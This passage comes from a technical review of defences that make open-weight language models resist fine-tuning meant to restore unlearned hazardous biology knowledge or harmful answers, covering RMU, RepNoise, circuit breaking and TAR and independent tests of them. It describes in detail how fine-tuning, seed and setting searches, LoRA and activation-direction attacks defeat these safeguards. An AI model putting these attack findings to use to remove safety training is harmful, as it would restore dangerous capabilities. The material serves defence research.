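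But a defence can fail against attacks that differ only slightly from the simulated ones. An intermediate version of TAR was trained without simulated attackers that started with retain text and then switched to biology. Two attacks of this kind raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues added such attackers to the training, accuracy under the same attacks reached only 29.7%. They could make this repair only because they had found the attack before release. The error with the random seeds revealed that even the order of the attacker's data affected how long the resistance lasted.

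Casper and colleagues observe that TAR, latent adversarial training and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks. They propose training against a more varied set, which might give more general resistance. The repair to TAR offers some support for this. Adding the new attackers lowered average accuracy over all 26 tests from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the two tests that prompted the change account for only about two points of that roughly ten-point drop. Accuracy on the other 24 must have fallen by about eight points on average, so training against one more kind of attack seems to have helped against others.

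With six simulated attackers and 750 passes, each attacker gets about 125 passes. Doubling the number of attackers would halve this unless the developer trained for longer. The developer could add attacks that take far less compute than 64 steps of fine-tuning, such as pruning a copy of the model or storing its weights at lower precision, and then apply the copy's gradients to the original as TAR does. To find out whether training on varied attacks had produced general resistance, the developer would need to leave some kinds of attack out of training and use them only in the tests.

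## Activation noising: making internal representations uninformative

In activation noising, the developer trains the model until its activations on forget text contain no information that later layers could use to answer or that an attacker's fine-tuning could build on. Training doesn't involve a simulated attacker, so it takes far less compute than TAR.

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The last layer's output determines the probabilities of the next token. Later layers receive the text only through the vectors that earlier layers output, called activations, so if passages on influenza and smallpox produce identical activations at some layer, later layers cannot treat them differently.

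### Noise as a target and noise as a disturbance

Activation noising is easy to confuse with latent adversarial training. Activation noising uses a loss that falls as the model's activations on forget text come to resemble noise, and they should still resemble it after release. Latent adversarial training trains the model to withstand shifts in its activations, but its own activations need not resemble noise.

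*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of earlier work. It groups RMU with methods that intervene inside the network, and latent adversarial training with methods for making unlearning more robust. A developer can combine the two kinds, as O'Brien and colleagues did with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training.

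### RMU: one random vector for all forget text

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP test, is the simplest of these methods. The developer picks a layer, draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. If h<sub>θ</sub>(x) stands for the activations at that layer and h<sub>0</sub>(x) for those of the original model, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

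The first term pulls the activation of every forget token towards the same point, c times u. The constant c is large, so the later layers receive a vector that is much longer than usual and unrelated to the text. The second term keeps the activations on retain text where they were.

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues gave the model one prompt that called it a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and another that called it an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. Training moved the model's activations on forget text in the resulting direction, from expert toward novice. This method, CUT, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, accuracy on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, so CUT also removed harmless knowledge close to the target.

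RMU may have a similar problem. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that existing methods of this kind disturb activations without regard to the features they encode, even though wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related failure of unlearning methods, in which words from the forget set can act like backdoor triggers and worsen the answers to harmless questions that contain them.

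### Representation Noising: a cloud of noise at every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, act on all the layers at once. Their method, RepNoise, needs pairs of examples in which the same harmful question has a harmful answer and a safe one. Its loss has three terms:

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

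The stability term is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers. The ascent term is the prediction loss on the harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, random vectors whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1.

In the theory behind the method, this distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In practice, Rosati and colleagues estimate the difference from samples, using the maximum mean discrepancy. Its squared form is

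$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,n)],$$

where a and a′ are activations, n and n′ are samples of noise, and k is close to 1 for vectors that are near each other and close to 0 for vectors that are far apart. The result is zero when the two groups have the same distribution.

At each training step, the developer computes this discrepancy at every layer and averages the results. The developer also averages the ascent term over layers, computing it at each one by feeding that layer's activations straight into the model's output stage. Both terms skip the tokens that the harmful and safe examples share, so training does not turn the question into noise. Because the ascent term can grow very large, Rosati and colleagues take its logarithm. They set α to 1 and β to 0.001 in their main tests, although their pseudocode swaps the two symbols.

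### Circuit breaking: a right angle to the old activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful output, even when a jailbreak has got past its refusal training. RMU's loss failed to converge in their set-up, and they concluded that the target did not have to be random. Their preferred loss makes the new activations perpendicular to the old ones:

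$$L = c_s \max\!\big(0,\, \cos(h_0(x_s), h_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r) \rVert_2.$$

x<sub>s</sub> is harmful text and x<sub>r</sub> is retain text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing the cosine below zero. During training, c<sub>s</sub> falls by half while c<sub>r</sub> rises from zero to the same value, so the developer breaks the harmful activations first and gives more weight to preserving the retain-text activations later.

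Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20. Each adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. Training ran for 150 steps with a batch size of 16 and took about 20 minutes on one GPU. A developer of an open-weight model would have to merge the adapters into the weights before release, since users could otherwise delete them.

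Across a range of jailbreaks, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. None of these attacks involved fine-tuning, but even without it the protection was weaker than these results suggested. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an attack that optimises the input vectors and reached a success rate of 100%, compared with the 9.6% and 15.7% that Zou and colleagues had measured with their own version. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so the released model could still produce the harmful answers.

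### The three targets on two vectors

A model with only two numbers in each activation is enough to compare the methods. Suppose two pieces of forget text originally produce the activations (3, 4) and (−1, 2), and RMU uses u = (0.6, −0.8) and c = 10.

| Method | Target | (3, 4) could become | (−1, 2) could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | One fixed point for all forget text | (6, −8) | (6, −8) |
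| RepNoise | All activations together resemble Gaussian noise | (0.5, −1.2) | (−0.9, 0.3) |
| Circuit breaking | Each activation at right angles to its original | (4, −3) | (2, 1) |

If RMU reached its target exactly, the two texts would be indistinguishable from their activations at this layer. RepNoise's noise term is less strict because it compares the activations with noise as a group. A trained model normally produces the same activations each time it reads the same text, so each text can keep distinct activations even if the group looks random. A later layer could then learn which activations belong to which text. In random mapping, the first stage of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues give each token its own random vector, so different tokens also remain distinguishable.

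Circuit breaking can leave all the information in the activations intact. For example, a model that rotated every activation by 90 degrees would change (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and (−1, 2) to (−2, −1), and its rerouting loss would be zero. The later layers could no longer use the activations, but reversing the rotation would restore them exactly.

### How RepNoise withstood fine-tuning

Rosati and colleagues defended Llama-2-7b-chat with 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and then attacked it by fine-tuning it on harmful answers from the same dataset. The attacks used batches of eight, so 1,000 examples took 125 steps and 10,000 took 1,250. The table gives a classifier's average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, for the model's answers to new questions.

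| Model | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00008 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00008 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The defence and the attack used the same examples here, which favours the defender. But RepNoise did almost as well when Rosati and colleagues split the data in half between the two, and when they left five categories of harm out of the defence and attacked with those. General ability fell only slightly, with MMLU accuracy going from 46% to 45%, and the model still learned harmless tasks as well as before. However, it complied with 71% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

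The last row shows why these scores are a limited measure of unlearning. A network with random weights has no knowledge of any subject, yet after training on 10,000 examples its answers scored higher than those of the fine-tuned Llama. The classifier evidently responds to text that sounds like a harmful answer, whether or not the content is correct. RepNoise's low scores are therefore evidence that the model resisted learning to write such answers, but they do not establish that it had lost hazardous knowledge.

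Stronger attacks succeeded. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 10,000 examples raised the score to 0.74, and two passes through the data also succeeded at 0.00008. The result depended heavily on the random seed. With one seed the defence held for three passes at 0.00008, while with another it failed in a single pass. A developer could therefore try several seeds to find a better defended model, but one successful run is weak evidence for the method.

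Fine-tuning on a slightly different dataset defeated the defence. Rosati and colleagues trained the defended model for 25 passes (about 50 steps) over 100 questions and answers from HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions. Harmfulness rose to 0.74, compared with only 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. When they added 230 other HEX-PHI examples to the defence, harmfulness after the HEX-PHI attack was 0.01. A RepNoise defence trained only on BeaverTails also made it easier to train the model to write toxic text. A weak attack raised its toxicity to 0.63, compared with 0.40 without a defence. A developer would therefore need examples similar to the attacker's.

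### How deep the change has to reach

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's resistance to the number of layers in which it removes information. To test this, they repeated the defence with some of the model's 32 layers frozen, so that training could not change them.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 10,000 examples, rate 0.00003 | 1,000 examples, rate 0.00006 |
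|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence was useless without changes to the earliest layers, possibly because frozen early layers keep producing the old activations, so an attacker has to retrain only the layers above them. On their own, the stability and ascent terms changed mainly the last layers, which may be why they gave so little protection. RMU may have a similar weakness, since it changes only three layers.

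In the table, freezing only the last layer let the larger attack succeed, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include that layer, oddly did not. Sensitivity to random seeds could explain this, and it is a reason not to read much into the smaller differences. The failure with layers 0 to 10 frozen is much clearer, since it appears in all three attacks.

### The argument from information

Rosati and colleagues support the method with a theoretical argument. Let X be the harmful text, Z the activations and Y the output. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so it cannot contain more information about the text than they do:

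$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

If the activations were noise independent of the text, the right-hand side would be zero, and the model could not predict harmful text from what it had read. Rosati and colleagues then extend this argument from the released model to fine-tuning. They model an attack as a path from the released weights θ<sub>0</sub> to weights θ<sub>*</sub> that predict harmful text well, and estimate the probability that training completes the path. They conclude that the weights with the least information in their activations also minimize this probability.

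The estimate is the product of two factors. One is

$$e^{-[L(\theta_*) - L(\theta_0)]},$$

where L is the loss on harmful text, and the other depends on the gradients along the path. Rosati and colleagues reason that destroying information raises the starting loss, which should make both factors smaller. In the formula as they print it, however, a higher starting loss makes the first factor larger. The argument then has to rest on the second, where they count large gradients as an obstacle. Meta-learning defences often rely on the opposite idea, that small gradients slow an attacker down.

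Activation noising also rests on a weaker premise, that information removed from the activations will be hard to restore by fine-tuning. The amount of information in the activations at release does not determine how far the weights must move to bring it back, and a small change to the weights may be enough to restore the old activations.

A single weight is enough to show this. Suppose a layer computes z = wx, with w = 1 originally, and the model outputs z. The defender sets w to 0, so the activation is 0 for every input and contains no information about the input. An attacker then trains on one example, with x = 2 and a target output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is (0 − 2) × 2 = −4, so the first step moves w to 0.4. The activation is now 0.4x. The output is still wrong, but after this one step anyone can recover x exactly by dividing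 the activation by 0.4.

A small change to the weights can always undo circuit breaking. The defence adds an adapter BA to each weight matrix it changes, so an attacker's adapter of the same size, −BA, would restore the original model exactly. Fine-tuning might not find that adapter, but the attacker only needs one that works about as well.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations, on every layer of their CUT models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Yet Tamirisa and colleagues showed that fine-tuning reverses most of the unlearning in RMU, the later version of the method. A linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, and CUT and RMU differ in their targets, but a failed probe is still poor evidence that relearning will be slow.

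Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise by training probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. In the setting that resisted fine-tuning best, the probes' average accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than in the undefended model, a difference that could be due to chance. A version that put far more weight on the ascent term lowered the probes' accuracy more but was less resistant to fine-tuning.

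The noise term did not work by itself either. Without the ascent term, harmfulness reached 0.77 after the weakest attack, compared with 0.47 for an undefended model. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising alone may remove irrelevant detail and so make representations easier to learn from. Without the noise term, the defence held against the weakest attack but failed against a stronger one, where harmfulness reached 0.71. Both terms therefore contribute to the resistance, but these results do not fit well with the explanation that noise leaves nothing to relearn from. They fit better with the later proof by Rosati and colleagues that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

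### Newer work on representations

Several papers from 2026 also target representations but change them more selectively. *RepSelect* (2026) restricts unlearning to a subspace, a limited set of directions, instead of driving whole activations towards noise. In tests on three models and five datasets, the forgotten answers were less likely than with any of five other methods after fine-tuning for up to ten passes through the data. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence recovered less than plain fine-tuning did, but this is limited reassurance because the attack may have been poorly designed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also emphasises particular directions, arguing that the minor components of representations matter for resistance.

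*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests its method by fine-tuning on either 10 forget examples or 1,000 retain examples. Ten examples is a very light attack compared with the 10,000 used against RepNoise. The paper also tests an attack that needs no fine-tuning. The attacker runs the original and unlearned models on forget text, subtracts one set of average activations from the other at each layer, and cancels the resulting "unlearned direction" while the model runs. RMU should be especially vulnerable to this attack because it pushes all forget text in the same direction.

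*DETER* (2026) compares RMU with gradient ascent on medical text during pretraining, in models of up to a billion parameters. The earlier intervention more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning at every model size.

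## The four families compared under independent tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defences, but three evaluations come from other teams. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise with small changes. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, searched for good attack settings against every model.

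Some of the evaluators have ties to the methods. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, is a co-author of the second evaluation, though RepNoise did badly in it. Stephen Casper worked on the second and third evaluations and led the review that named the four families.

The table sets the outside results beside the developers' own. "Untested" means that none of the three evaluations covered the family.

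| Family | What it relies on | Attacks it prepares for | How long it lasted in developers' tests | How long it lasted in others' tests | Cost in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The knowledge sits in parts that the model can spare | None in particular | A pruned concept returned within about 3,750 steps | Untested | Accuracy on general text fell 5% when accuracy on code fell about 35% |
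| Meta-learning | Some starting weights make harmful training slow or destructive | Fine-tuning like the attack in the objective | SEAM: 250 steps in the main tests | Untested | SEAM: about one point before an attack |
| Training under tampering | Resistance to simulated attacks carries over to real ones | Fine-tuning, small weight changes or shifts in activations | TAR: first 5,000 steps, later hundreds | TAR: held for 16 steps, failed in some runs of 1,000 | TAR: 11 points on MMLU, 70 points on a mathematics test |
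| Activation noising | Fine-tuning cannot easily rebuild activations that carry no information | Harmful fine-tuning, without simulating it | RepNoise: 10,000 examples, or 1,250 steps | RepNoise, RMU and circuit breaking: failed within 16 steps | 3 to 5 points on MMLU |

Each row is based on only one or a few methods. The pruning figure comes from Lo and colleagues' experiment on relearning. The attackers in these tests were also trying to restore different things. TAR's developers removed biology knowledge, while SEAM's and RepNoise's developers tried to stop models from giving harmful answers. The table therefore can't show which family is best, and its only evidence for pruning and meta-learning comes from the methods' own developers.

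### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues stayed within the limits the two defences' developers had set. They used only fine-tuning and attacked the models the developers had released.

The independent test of RepNoise used the original code, data and settings, changing only the order of the attack data. The code had always presented this data in the same order, so the test shuffled it and ran each attack five times. The published results were within the range of these runs. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

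They then repeated three of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had used on TAR, each 1,000 steps long. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. With five random seeds, the best run of every attack passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

The attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used library. A modest change to how the learning rate varied during the attack had a similar effect against TAR. Under some of the original settings, the first gradients were so large that they probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Steadier training avoided this damage, and accuracy recovered consistently. TAR's resistance may therefore depend partly on instability in the attacker's training,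 which ordinary good practice removes.

Some attacks worked without using any of the removed material. Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set largely restored its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Both results suggest that the defences had only hidden what they were meant to remove.

Question format could also change the result. The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format, then had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answers from the model's replies. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

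A second TAR model, trained after the contamination in the retain data was corrected, no longer showed this jump, but it had trouble with harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the replies, which is high when text is garbled. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

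The damage extended well beyond biology:

| Test | Original model | Second TAR model |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench, conversation, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 18.8 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU would miss most of this, because a damaged model can choose among four options much more easily than it can write out a solution. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's low scores often came from nonsensical output. The last row shows a separate problem. After unlearning biology, the model answered other kinds of harmful requests more often, apparently because the unlearning had weakened its earlier refusal training.

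Tamirisa and colleagues have responded mainly by revising their work. They released the second model independently of this evaluation and asked Qi and colleagues to report results for it. They also reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. In their paper, they thank five members of the other team for useful discussions. They call TAR the first method to be robust under the red-teaming evaluation they consider, a claim limited to one set of attacks.

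### Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each, which made 65 models with the public TAR model included. Five of their eleven attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its embeddings or activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

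To compare the models before any attack, they combined forgetting and general ability in an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}.$$

W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is general ability, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. U is a weighted average of MMLU (1/4), AGIEval, another multiple-choice test (1/4), and conversation (1/2). A model whose WMDP-Bio accuracy fell to chance with no loss of general ability would score 1. TAR lowered W by 0.42 but also lowered U by 0.38, so it scored (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or about 0.09.

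The table gives results for the version of each method with the highest unlearning score. The last accuracy column is for whichever tampering attack worked best.

| Method | Unlearning score | Conversation, out of 10 | MMLU | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after tampering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No unlearning | 0.00 | 7.8 | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.17 | 1.3 | 52% | 25% | 67% |
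| RMU | 0.84 | 6.8 | 59% | 26% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 7.1 | 60% | 32% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 7.1 | 59% | 29% | 65% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 7.6 | 61% | 26% | 66% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 1.2 | 54% | 28% | 36% |

Two methods outside the four families ended at 71% and 64%. A single fine-tuning step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

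How well a method unlearned before an attack did not predict how well it resisted the attack. Circuit breaking had the best unlearning score, but tampering restored nearly all of the accuracy it had removed. RMU resisted better than RepNoise, although only RepNoise was designed to withstand fine-tuning. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help in these tests either.

Only TAR stayed anywhere near the guessing level, but Che and colleagues considered this unremarkable because the model could barely hold a conversation. Qi and colleagues found milder damage, with a score of 5.3 out of 10 on a conversation test, which suggests that the two teams measured fluency differently. Both teams found that TAR made the model noticeably worse.

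The comparison may understate how well some methods work. Each one got only 1,600 forget examples of at most 512 tokens, whereas RepNoise's developers had used 10,000 pairs of answers. Che and colleagues also chose which version of each method to report by its unlearning score before the attack, so the table may leave out versions that scored lower but resisted the attack for longer. All 65 models came from the same original model.

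Different kinds of tampering largely exposed the same weaknesses. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked across the models. Fine-tuning on biology text differed somewhat from the other attacks and was usually the most effective. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. A developer with time for only one kind of test would therefore learn the most from fine-tuning.

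### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests, so their results are only indirect evidence about unlearning. They tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings.

The tests measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complies. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth of its starting value. Without this limit, a search for the most harmful attack settings can produce a model that complies with everything but retains little knowledge. In one model, the settings that scored highest for harmfulness cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

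Even with this limit, the search found an attack on each of the 21 models that raised its harmfulness above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. TAR was the most resistant of the five. Its harmfulness reached at most 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45%. About eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Since the permitted loss depends on the starting score, a successful attack on TAR could leave the attacker with a model that gets about 16% on this test and would be of little use.

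Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With Booster, which simulates a single harmful step, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended version's on both models for which they give this comparison. T-Vaccine (a relative of Vaccine) and the defence CTRL reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

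Recommended settings can put a defence at a disadvantage when the attacker can search for the best settings, so in a smaller experiment the defences were also tuned. Booster and a version of TAR were tuned against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. Against that attack, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every tuned defence. These defences may therefore be useful to a company whose customers' data contains a few harmful examples, but they offer little protection against someone who sets out to remove the safeguard.

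Larger models were also vulnerable. In a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples and no added defence, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Why developers and outsiders get different results

Casper and colleagues report that defences consistently last longer in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best independent result the reviewers know of is only several hundred steps. When a method lasts longer, the model has usually lost general knowledge and fluency. The reviewers make an exception for models pretrained on filtered text, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, which they say resist thousands of steps.

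Part of this gap comes from comparing a count of examples with a count of steps, since RepNoise's 10,000 examples took only 1,250 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the review's comparison but give the developers' figure in steps, which makes the gap look several times wider than it is. Some of the gap is real, though, because Qi and colleagues broke both defences with attacks that were as long as the developers' own and used nearly the same settings.

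One reason is how thoroughly each side searches for a successful attack. Suppose a defence fails under 5% of all reasonable settings, and each trial picks one at random. The chance of finding at least one failure in n trials is

$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

A developer who tries four settings has a 19% chance of seeing the unlearning fail, while an outsider who tries 40 has an 87% chance. Automatic searches are more likely to find a failure because they concentrate on promising settings. An attacker can also improve the odds by repeating a failed attack with different random seeds.

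Developers also tend to test a narrow range of attacks. TAR's first evaluation included 28 attackers, but 20 of them fine-tuned on the same biology text with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and those were the ones that defeated the defense. An average over all 28 gives those two little weight, and a developer could reduce that weight further by adding attacks the model already resists.

The choice of metric can even reverse a ranking. By accuracy after the strongest attack, TAR was clearly the best method in Che and colleagues' comparison. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead followed models through 500 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous material and tested them every 100 steps. Their measure is the area under the curve of safety times capability,

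$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\,\text{Capability}(t)\,dt,$$

where safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. It gives credit to a model that holds out for 400 steps over one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same place. It also penalises a model that is safe only because it has stopped working. Out of eleven models, TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the main results.

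TAR's average safety score over the attack was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would get about 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. This would look like excellent resistance if only accuracy were measured.

This measure also has problems. It works well for detecting a collapsed model, but it does not separate resistance from general ability. Phi-3 Mini scored highest, although it has no special defence against tampering. Latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and circuit breaking 0.297, while the undefended comparison model scored 0.316. With only 100 questions in each test, differences this small may be due to chance. The defences were also built on Llama 3, while the comparison model was the later Llama 3.1.

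Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims. They point to the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a language model would specify the kinds of attack, the data and the number of steps, and report the worst result the testers found. It would also have to list the attacks it leaves out. Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in May 2026 that current defences also fail against methods simpler than fine-tuning (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*).

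### Missing comparisons and developers' reporting

No benchmark yet compares all four families, as Casper and colleagues noted in their review. TamperBench makes only part of the comparison, since its defences are mostly forms of training under tampering or changes to representations, and it measures refusal. Che and colleagues measured knowledge removal but used pruning only as an attack. A complete comparison would test every family with the same model, forget set and defence budget, and search equally hard for attacks against each.

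Developers of widely used open-weight models have published little that would help. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that released language models in 2025 and picked the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They read the technical documentation for each one's most downloaded model or model family, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the ten reports mentions training for tamper resistance. Six mention selecting training data for safety, some in only a few sentences, and only OpenAI reports testing its model under tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models thoroughly test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.

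Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may use a method without reporting it. They also suggest that the methods may not yet be good enough to use, which the independent tests make plausible. TAR, the defence that held out best in those tests, removed most of the model's ability to solve mathematical word problems, and few developers would accept that loss in a model they wanted people to download.

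## Why a small training budget after pretraining may limit all four

Independent tests have found no unlearning method that both resists fine-tuning for long and leaves the model in good condition. This may be because developers apply these defences after pretraining, using a tiny fraction of the data and training that gave the model its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar, attributing the failures partly to a focus on post-training. If the small budget is the cause, developers could improve existing methods by running them for longer on more text, but otherwise they need different methods.

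### How much training each defence gets

The table gives the defence budgets for five methods. The RMU figure comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, who ran RMU to compare it with TAR. The last column gives the number of training steps run on copies of the model to simulate an attacker.

| Method | Training of the released model | Simulated attack steps |
|---|---|---:|
| RMU | 250 steps | None |
| RepNoise | 10,000 pairs of answers | None |
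| Circuit breaking | 150 steps in batches of 16 | None |
| TAR | 750 steps, after an initial safeguard | 48,000 |
| MUDMAN | 96 steps | 96 |

Sondej and colleagues measure MUDMAN's training in forward and backward passes through the model. They used 480 passes to unlearn biology, or 96 loops of five passes each.

Che and colleagues gave each method 1,600 forget examples, which held at most 820,000 tokens in total. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, at least 670,000 times as many.

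TAR's budget is far larger. Its simulated attackers process about 3.1 million passages. If each passage has 256 tokens, the limit for most of TAR's biology text, the total is 786 million tokens. That is 0.14% of the 550 billion pretraining tokens, but more than twice the 305 million tokens in the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models.

### The argument and its premises

The case for blaming the budget has four premises:

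1. Pretraining builds knowledge of a subject from very many examples and spreads it through the weights.
2. A post-training defence sees a narrow sample of that knowledge and makes few updates, because of the cost and the need to preserve other abilities.
3. The defence therefore changes the model mainly on the text and attacks it has met.
4. An attacker can use other text, other settings and more steps.

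If all four are true, an attacker should usually be able to find a quick way back to the knowledge.

**Knowledge from many examples.** Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A filter built by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much text such knowledge comes from. They listed keywords from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, then removed every training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. If those documents were of average length, they held about 47 billion tokens, roughly 300 times as many as the forget set. The researchers deliberately made the filter remove too much, so many of these documents must have been harmless.

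O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents. If so, a defence might need less text than the size of the corpus suggests, provided its forget set covered the right facts. The amount of text also does not determine how widely a model spreads a fact through its weights. Orgad and colleagues found more direct evidence of how widely facts are spread when they could not prune them without damaging the rest of the model.

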